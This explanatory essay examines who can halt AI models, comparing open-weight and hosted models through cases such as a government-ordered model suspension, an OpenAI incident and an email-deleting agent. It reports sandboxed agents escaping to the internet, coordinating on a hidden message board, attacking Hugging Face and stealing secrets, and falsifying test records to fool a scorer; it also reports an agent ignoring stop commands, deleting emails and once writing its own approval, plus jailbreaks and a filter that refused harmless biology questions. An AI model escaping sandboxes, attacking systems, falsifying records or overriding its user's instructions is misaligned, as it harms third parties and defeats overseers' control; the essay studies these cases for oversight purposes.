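# Open-Weight AI Models and the Power to Halt Harmful AI: Local Control Against Central Recall

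## What it means to halt an AI model, and who can do it

An artificial intelligence model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training, which means running an enormous number of examples through the model and adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs improve. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

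Who can stop an AI model depends on whether its developer keeps the weights private or publishes them. A developer that keeps them private can withdraw the model from everybody in one step. Once it publishes them, people can run the model on their own machines and switch it off there, but nobody can withdraw or repair every copy. People disagree about whether publishing weights leaves society better or worse able to stop harmful AI, and in the summer of 2026 the dispute reached governments and most of the large technology companies.

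### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and its weights stay there. People send requests through a website or app, and programs send them through a programming interface (API). Because every request passes through the provider's servers, the provider can read it, refuse it, close the account that sent it or quickly replace the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. In a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA described three consequences of publishing weights. Other people can customise the model in ways the developer never planned. The developer can no longer control users or see what they do with the model. And users can run the model on their own or rented computers, so their data need not go to the developer.

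Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so the models are not quite open source. Some also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but this is a weak control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Self-hosting means running a model on hardware one owns or rents, without the developer's involvement. The difficulty depends mostly on the model's size. Small models fit on a good home computer, but the largest do not. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights (闫, 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*). Even at one byte per weight, it needs 2.8 terabytes of fast memory to run. An organisation that wants such a model will often rent machines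 from a cloud company. It may also pay a hosting provider to run the open weights, an arrangement that the law firm Cooley describes in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). For the provider's customers, the model is hosted, and the provider can cut off their access, although other people also have copies of the weights.

By late 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts the leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind and the leading American model, Amazon's Ergo, about six. Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi also make strong open-weight models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was briefly the best open-weight model in September (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*).

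### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Developers try to prevent harm before anyone has to halt a model, and it matters where they put the safeguards. A built-in safeguard is part of the model's weights. For example, the developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns little about the subject. A surrounding safeguard is outside the weights, such as a filter that checks requests and answers, a system that monitors usage, or a ban on an account.

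Users of a hosted model cannot tamper with the safeguards around it, because these run on the provider's servers. A developer that publishes weights can publish a filter alongside them, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable, though still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Built-in safeguards come with the weights, but a person who has the weights can undo them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small amount of data.

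Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. People get past refusals with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which can weaken its safeguards. But the provider can notice these problems and respond. It can halt one dangerous use with a new filter and leave the model running for everything else.

### Four levels of halting

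Halting an AI means stopping the harm it does. This can involve four very different tasks: stopping one running copy, ending one user's access, stopping every copy of a model, or stopping a capability wherever it appears. Researchers might discover, for example, that a model is good at helping people break into computer systems. Epoch AI found a similar case in an October 2026 report, listed on its page *Open-weight models*. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 each.

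One way to halt an AI model is to stop a single running copy. Suppose a company has built an agent by connecting a model to tools that let it take actions over many steps, and the agent starts probing a stranger's network. Whoever runs the machine can stop the agent by closing the program, cutting its connection or canceling the passwords it uses, no matter who made the model. But this stops only that copy, and only if the person running the machine wants to stop it. An intruder who started the agent for this purpose would not want to.

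**One user's access.** The intruder can restart the agent, so a lasting halt means taking away their access to the model. If the model is hosted, the provider can close the intruder's account, forcing them to find a new identity or provider. A self-hosting intruder has no such account, but the police could seize the machine, or a cloud company could end the rental. Even then, the intruder could start again with a copy of the model file saved on another disk.

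**Every copy of a model.** The problem may lie more with the model, which helps anyone who asks, than with one intruder. The provider of a hosted model can take it off its servers or filter out break-in requests for all customers at once. Halting every copy of an open-weight model would mean reaching the file on the download site, the copies people have already saved, and the derivatives, which are modified, compressed or merged versions that may have other names. The developer can remove its own upload and ask the site to take down others, but it cannot remotely delete or change saved copies.

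**A capability wherever it appears.** Withdrawing one model completely would not end break-ins with AI, because other models may have the same skill or soon acquire it. Britain's AI institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A provider that withdraws a hosted model because of its hacking skill therefore probably gains some months before comparable skill appears in an open model that nobody can withdraw. Since no single switch can halt the capability everywhere, the remaining options are to act on many developers together, for instance by requiring tests before release, or to repair the software that the models help people attack. The months gained are valuable mainly if somebody uses them for such repairs.

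People who argue about halting an open-weight model often misunderstand each other because some mean a running copy and others mean the model as a whole. One person may be right that the owner can always switch off a running copy, and another may be right that nobody can switch off the model as a whole any more.

### Who holds a switch, and how to judge it

The user, the provider and various outside parties can each have the power to halt a model. A user has local control, the power to stop, change or keep running the copy on their own system. A provider has central control, the power to stop, restrict or change a model for all its users at once. The provider is often also the developer, but need not be. Krywko (2026) noted in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 allowed other organisations to host and modify the model. Each of these hosts can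 halt it only for its own customers.

Outside control is the power of a third party, such as a cloud company, a download site or a court, to stop someone else's copy. It matters most for self-hosted models, where users have direct access to the weights. A contributor to Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on a dangerous open-weight model could work through download sites such as Hugging Face and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but concedes that US law cannot easily reach facilities abroad. NTIA observed that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is someone to receive a legal demand, than small models that fit on a private machine.

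Any of these switches can be judged by who may use it, how many copies it reaches, how fast it works, and whether its effect can be reversed.

The first test is complicated because the company that operates a switch may not be the one that decides when to use it. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply with a national-security order from the US government. That switch had about as much reach and speed as a switch can have. A user who closes a program on a home computer acts just as fast but stops only one copy. A court order could in principle cover a great many copies, but it can take weeks to obtain, while a break-in can be over in an afternoon.

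People are more willing to halt a model when they can reverse the decision. A provider that withdraws a model by mistake can restore it the next day, so it can act on a suspicion. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back after publication. People who want to restrict releases therefore want models tested beforehand, even though that is when there is the least evidence about them.

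### The two arguments

The two camps agree on most of the mechanics but disagree about whether it is more dangerous for developers or customers to lose control. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, defends open weights but acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the letter within days. He holds that open weights may carry a higher risk because nobody can withdraw them, but he opposes banning them as a category and accepts that they give customers more control.

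Advocates of self-hosting argue that the power to switch off a model for everyone can be abused. The June order cut off all customers of two models, including those who had done nothing wrong. "The off-switch exists, and now we know who controls it," wrote Blockchain Commons, a group that promotes what it calls self-sovereign computing. Once the weights are on one's own hardware, according to the blog post *The Day the Model Went Dark*, "no vendor and no government can reach in and disable them". The owner can examine and alter the model, and can stop it as soon as it misbehaves, without appealing to a company that may be slow, unwilling or itself at fault. Central safeguards can also obstruct people who are trying to stop harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts how commercial providers blocked the company's requests while it was analysing an attack on its own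 systems, because their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. On this view, spreading control among many owners makes it harder to abuse and limits the damage when any one company fails.

The opposing argument is that the power to halt a model matters most when the person running it doesn't want it stopped. A firm will turn off its own agent if it goes wrong, but an intruder or someone with worse intentions will not, so local control is weakest where a halt is most needed. Only a provider can stop every copy at once, including those in hostile hands, and only while it alone has the weights. Releasing the weights also gives up the monitoring that might have revealed misuse, and it makes flaws harder to repair. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can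 fix a flaw for everyone, whereas the developer of an open one cannot make anyone install an update. Defenders may also gain less from open models than attackers do. Amodei gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building a defence would take years even if all went well. If harm on that scale is possible, one person who keeps a copy running could cause it, so the developer's last chance to prevent it comes before it publishes the weights.

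## How a provider switches off a hosted model

A provider that wants to stop harm from a hosted model rarely has to turn the model off. It can suspend an account, add a filter, slow the service, disable a capability or go back to an earlier version, all of which keep most of the service running. In the summer of 2026, no US rule required AI companies to keep a way to shut off their models, according to Representative Lieu's office, which was promoting a bill to create one.

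### From one account to the whole model

A provider suspends an account by rejecting requests that carry the account's password or API key. It first has to notice the misuse and trace it to the account, which requires records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the records help it study jailbreaks, and concedes that the policy has real drawbacks with customers. If a company has built a model into its own product, the provider may see only the company's key, and suspending that key cuts off everyone who uses the product. Some businesses therefore want more selective controls of their own. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request,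 session or agent, or a whole company account, by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

A filter applies to every customer but blocks only certain requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block the model's answer when they detect a forbidden task. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories. It wants the classifiers to block everything that mainly helps criminals, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as developing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack. Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, often gets through. Plainly defensive work should nearly always get through.

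Anthropic can make such a filter stricter by widening what it calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests it blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. If a newly discovered trick requires a new classifier, the company needs a description of the trick and time to train the classifier. Filters of this kind can't be used to reliably distinguish a tester who has a client's permission from an intruder, because both may type the same words. Anthropic therefore blocks both until it has a better way to recognise legitimate professionals.

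A provider can slow the service by capping the number of requests that an account, or all accounts together, can send in a given time. Providers already measure usage for commercial reasons. When Fable 5 came back in July, for instance, many subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The same kind of limit can hold back an agent that needs thousands of attempts to get into a system, and give staff time to look at what it is doing, but it does little against somebody who needs only one dangerous answer.

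Whether a provider can disable a capability depends on where the capability comes from. A model browses the web or runs programs through tools that the provider connects and can disconnect. OpenAI paused all tool use by its most capable models after an incident in September 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Skill at finding software flaws, by contrast, is part of the weights and hard to separate from ordinary programming skill, so a provider can't switch it off and has to rely on filters and on choosing its customers. For example, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

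A provider can go back to an earlier version if it has kept that version running and has enough computers to serve everyone who returns to it. Customers may also need time to switch, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check contracts, data rules and their own validation procedures before they send work to a substitute model. The earlier version also has to be safer with respect to the problem that prompted the change, and the provider should test this before relying on it.

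The last resort is to stop the model for everyone. The provider needs control over every server that runs it, and a large model runs on many. Axios notes that no single switch shuts it down. Data centres also have backups to keep the service running if one part fails, and a company may not control all the centres its model runs in, according to Bloomberg reporting that Stan summarises. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, even though customers could reach it through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own website and API.

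### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026. By then, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, but Anthropic warned at the launch that someone probably would eventually.

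Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

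The department was using export controls, which are rules about who may receive sensitive technology. Giving a foreigner access to such technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US government had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order did not bar American customers, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Checking location would not have been enough, because the order covered foreigners living in America. Asking each account holder for a passport would not have been enough either, because many people use the models through other companies' software. A sales tool or an automated agent may send requests to the API on behalf of an employee whom Anthropic knows nothing about. Anthropic therefore excluded everybody the same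 day, as this was the only quick way to be sure of excluding every foreign national. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected. In its statement that evening, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt every new release. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a fair and open process set out in law. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei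 resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own platforms and then through cloud providers.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says these promises extend earlier cooperation. *Fable's Return and Fallout* treats the classifier as part of an agreement with the government,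 which seems the more natural reading given the order of events.

The suspension cut off every customer of both models, in every country, within hours of the order. The government and Anthropic reversed it after 19 days, but the model that returned was more restricted. Some users soon complained that it refused basic biology questions and more of their coding work, and CyberScoop expected the new filter to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems.

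The Commerce Department decided when Anthropic should use the switch, and the customers had no say at all.

### Too broad, on too little evidence

Because the step was reversible, the government did not need conclusive evidence to take it. It had a report of a new model producing exploit code within days of its launch, and it could not know at first what else the technique could unlock. If the technique had unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, a two-week delay would have seemed a small loss. Nearly all the public detail about the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play it down.

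Still, Anthropic's later tests cast doubt on whether there was an emergency. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

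The order was also badly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American, so a ban on foreigners would not have stopped a domestic criminal from using it. The government used export controls, which govern who receives a technology, because they were the tool it had. A filter aimed at the jailbreak technique, one of the mildest measures a provider has, finally settled the dispute. If Anthropic and the government had started with that approach, perhaps with a stricter safety margin while the new classifier was being trained, most customers might have noticed only some extra refusals.

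Five senators criticised the process in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the security concerns may have been real, but objected that the department had relied on an "infrequently used authority" and then negotiated for 18 days out of public view, so that nobody could tell what standard Anthropic had failed or what would satisfy the government next time. They asked for published criteria and a procedure that gives a company notice, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, also saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode. The government may not need a formal order to limit access to a model. On 26 June OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

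In June there was no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have received a serious rating, but one that produced the same output today would get a 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

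That jailbreak would also rate at or near 0 if Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate. Critics may fairly object that a company drafting the scale after such a dispute has an interest in what counts as zero. But some such scale would at least let a government and a provider argue about the same thing before one of them moves to switch the model off.

### When the provider does not notice

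In July 2026 OpenAI had the opposite problem. It held every copy of the models involved on its own computers and could stop them without anyone's permission, but for more than a week it did not know that it should.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out to the internet through an internal server that supplied their software packages. They also used this server as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluator METR carried out with Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them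 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the timings below come from OpenAI's own account.

There had been warnings since late May, when an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package server and it failed. The security team found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The team rebuilt it, removed the exposed credentials and let the tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the people in charge of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant. They left the agents running, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

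The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did nothing to end it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, but METR could not find out why. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an intrusion into the company's own systems, and this alert finally led to a halt. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud service and gained full control of one of the underlying machines. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that the same credentials had been stolen.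 OpenAI realised only then that its models were the attackers.

Shutting down all the models involved took longer. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI had complete legal and physical control over the models, but it took ten days from the decisive alert to find the last running version.

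The delay came mostly because OpenAI had not run its existing chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. These monitors read the working notes a model writes before it acts and look for signs of misbehaviour. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after using lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may involve a different kind.

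Agents may also tamper with the record of what they did. METR found that some had worked out how to make a test record show a different command from the one they ran, in order to fool the automatic scorer. It saw small-scale falsification of this sort in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Anyone who builds a switch that depends on such logs will want to prevent agents from altering them.

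### OpenAI's plans for automatic shutdown

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff are expected to pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe monitor alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These alerts page staff at any hour. Under the new rule, the staff who looked at the 27 June alert would have had to show that the run was harmless before letting it continue.

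OpenAI is also building tools to halt all tests of a given type of agent or task across its systems, and to end a test when the people it pages do not answer. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) describes a letter in which the company told two members of Congress much the same.

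An incident on 20 September was an early test of these arrangements. An agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan. If the alert was of the most severe kind, staff overran the 30-minute limit by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

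Faster responses are possible. On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers while testing OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection.

Automatic shutdown would remove the slow human step, but it can be no better than the monitor that triggers it. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. A more sensitive monitor will also stop more harmless work, much as Fable 5's stricter filter blocks more harmless requests. Automatic switches therefore suit internal tests better than public services, at least until monitors improve, because stopping a test by mistake only delays a laboratory's work, while shutting down a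 model that hospitals or banks rely on could do real harm.

### Comparable models elsewhere

However well a provider's switch works, it stops only that provider's model. On 16 June, four days after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model that anyone in the world could download, while Fable 5 was unavailable even to Americans. In an assessment completed on 8 July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

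GLM-5.2 was not an equal substitute. CAISI put its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability near that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The suspension therefore withheld some cyber ability that attackers could not get from GLM-5.2.

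But the government had acted because of the Amazon report, and that report described a much more ordinary skill. Opus 4.6 was one of the models that reproduced the exploit code in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic does not list GLM-5.2 among the models it tried, but GLM-5.2 has about the same cyber ability as Opus 4.6 and could probably have reproduced the code too. It also had weaker safeguards, which CAISI found allow it to help agents develop exploits even if a self-hosting user has not tampered with them. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have had an adequate replacement within the week, with no provider monitoring its use.

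The senators feared that sudden suspensions would push law-abiding customers the same way. Companies and allied governments that cannot predict when an American model will disappear may adopt Chinese ones as insurance. Some customers did turn to open models for continuity. The letter from Senator Gillibrand's office mentions a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but this is weak evidence of what customers did, and investors may have been reacting to other news. The incentive to move is still real, and it makes future suspensions less effective, because no provider can cut off customers who have moved to a self-hosted model.

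## What a self-hosting user can and cannot stop

People who run a model on their own machines also have to stop it themselves when something goes wrong. If the model only answers questions, closing the program ends the problem. An agent is harder to stop, because it may have started other programs and usually has passwords to accounts elsewhere.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, struggled to stop an agent on her own computer. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's email, files and chat apps. It ran on a Mac mini, and Yue gave it instructions from her phone. She told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent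 began deleting emails without asking.

Yue blames the size of the inbox. Every email an agent reads takes up part of the language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window is nearly full, the agent software replaces the earlier text with a short summary, a step called compaction. Yue thinks her instruction to wait got lost in the summary. Outsiders cannot check this because the session logs are not public, according to CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*.

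Her explanation is plausible, though. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an inbox of 460 emails and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told the agent to suggest deletions but wait for permission to act, which their scripted user never gave. The agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. The 30% is a rough figure because the 100 sessions branched from only 20 original runs. Closed models have the same weakness. In the team's wider tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of such instructions, depending on the setting.

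### Shutting down an agent, step by step

The owner first has to notice the problem. Yue noticed because OpenClaw was posting the agent's commands in her chat, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Most messages of this kind appear only if the user has turned on a detailed display, and users can also hide them, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. An owner who doesn't see these messages might not learn of the deletions until they find their inbox empty. A hosted model's provider may use staff and software to monitor for misuse, but these can also miss an attack, as OpenAI's did in July.

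A user can next tell the agent to stop, but it may not obey. At 6:00 pm Yue asked her agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept deleting.

Yue's messages probably failed to stop the agent because they went to the model. OpenClaw's Gateway, the component that receives the user's messages, carries out certain commands itself and passes everything else to the model as conversation. *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that several users told Yue a plain "stop" was one of these commands. Her longer messages apparently did not match it, so whether the agent stopped depended on the model's response.

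OpenClaw's developers expanded the list within days. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and accepted commands with exclamation marks. The current list includes all three of Yue's phrases, "halt", "please stop" and equivalents in several other languages. By default, any other message does not interrupt the running task. The model receives it at the next pause between steps and may or may not change course. Owners can change this setting so that every new message interrupts the agent, which seems safer for an agent that can delete things. According to All Things How, the Gateway also ignores commands from senders the owner has not approved. That keeps strangers out, but it could block an owner who writes from an unapproved account in an emergency.

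Yue finally ran to the Mac mini and killed all the agent's processes (the programs it was running). This worked because the operating system ends a process regardless of what the model outputs. This method can still fail if the owner ends the wrong process. OpenClaw has separate commands for ending the current session and stopping the Gateway, and a duplicate Gateway can keep running after the owner stops the first. Stopping programs that the agent started in the background requires another command. OpenClaw's documentation advises asking the agent to run it, which is little help when the agent is misbehaving.

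Restarting the computer may not stop a misbehaving agent either. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, in version 2026.9.2 some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This helps when a power cut interrupts a long job, but an owner who has just killed an agent should make sure its task does not start again.

An owner who can't find the right process can disconnect the network or the power. Without a network, the agent cannot reach email, websites or other people's computers. An agent that uses a hosted model also loses the model, so it cannot work out its next step. An agent whose model runs on the same machine could keep deleting local files, so disconnecting the network is a slightly weaker remedy for a self-hosted model. Cutting the power stops both kinds of agent, along with everything else on the machine. Neither step stops a program that the agent has already started on another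 computer. An owner who rents the machine has to shut it down through the cloud company's website.

Revoking the agent's passwords and keys stops more, because the mail service or bank will then refuse its requests wherever they come from. This is easiest if the agent never shared the owner's accounts. The Fountain Institute's *I Bought a Mac Mini to Try OpenClaw* describes an agent with a guest account on the computer and its own Gmail address, both of which the owner could have closed without losing anything important. But the owner has to know about every key the agent holds, including any it found or created. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet in July even after staff had removed the exposed credentials.

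Finally, after stopping the agent, the owner still has to undo the damage. Yue's agent had archived or trashed hundreds of emails, which an owner can usually recover for a while. But nobody can recall an email the agent has sent to a client, and a payment may be hard to get back.

Preventing an action is safer than having to stop it, and here too it matters whether the protection depends on the model. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent apologised to Yue and promised to ask for approval in future. It saved this as a rule in a memory file, which survives compaction, but the model still has to follow the rule. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, it wrote something resembling the user's approval itself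 and then deleted an email. Their email tool had no separate approval step. A tool that cannot delete anything until the owner presses a button would have prevented all of these deletions, whatever the summary left out.

### Which model Yue's agent was using

Nobody seems to have publicly established which model Yue's agent used, but it was more likely a hosted model than an open-weight one. OpenClaw works with any model, but the readme in a copy of its code recommends Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from Anthropic. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a post on Hugging Face's site, also reports that OpenClaw worked far better with Claude.

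The Mac mini does not show that Yue was running a local model. A Fountain Institute writer bought one to run everything locally, but found the local models too slow to use and switched to a hosted Claude model. Wang and colleagues call their own set-up consistent with the incident, but this does not identify the model Yue used.

Where the model ran made little difference to the shutdown, because Yue ran the agent software and could kill its processes either way. If the model was hosted, its provider could also have cut her off, but only by realising within minutes that she did not want the emails deleted. The case therefore does little to settle the argument over open weights, but it is good evidence that an owner needs a way to stop the agent from outside the model, which anyone who runs the agent software has.

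Yue also had a strong reason to use hers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists her as both a deployer of the agent and one of the people it harmed.

### Power to halt and power to resist a halt

Open weights also let the owner halt what a model is doing, or keep it running when somebody else wants it halted. Advocates of self-hosting often describe both powers as control, but they have very different effects on safety.

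The best-known advantage of self-hosting is that the model keeps running when a provider withdraws its service. This only gives the user the power to resist being cut off, and it protects a criminal from a justified suspension as much as a hospital from a mistaken one.

A self-hosting owner can keep an old version of a model for as long as they like. If a new version starts giving bad medical advice, the owner can go back to the old one without waiting for the developer to agree that there is a problem. But if the developer finds a dangerous flaw in the old version and asks everybody to stop using it, the owner can ignore the request.

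The power to refuse an update also lets an owner resist unwanted changes. Some Fable 5 users would have liked that power in July, when the model came back with a filter that blocked harmless biology questions. But an owner can also refuse a useful repair, often just by doing nothing. OpenClaw, which is agent software and not a model, gained an automatic updater in the same week as Yue's accident, but its developers left it off by default (OpenClaw, 2026). The longer list of stop phrases therefore reached only those owners who installed the new version or had switched the updater on. For anyone still running the old version, typing "STOP OPENCLAW" would work no better than it had for Yue.

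Inspecting a model can help its owner decide whether to stop it, but inspection alone does not stop it. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, so owners learn more by testing the same copy repeatedly. Wang and colleagues, for example, saved their agent's state at the moment of compaction and then restarted it with five different messages, such as "Continue." and "Go on." An owner can run this kind of test privately, on their own data, and be sure the model will not change between the test and its use. Customers can also test a hosted model, but the provider may update it afterward.

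Few owners have the time or skill for such tests, and even experts may not find the cause of a failure. Before the accident, Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. Afterwards she said she might have missed something and had not worked it out yet.

### What customers did in June 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave customers a reason to want the power to resist a suspension. Digital Today, citing a CNBC report of 16 June, describes companies reconsidering their reliance on closed models and taking more interest in ones they could run themselves. The research and advisory firm Gartner told its clients to think harder about which suppliers and governments they depended on.

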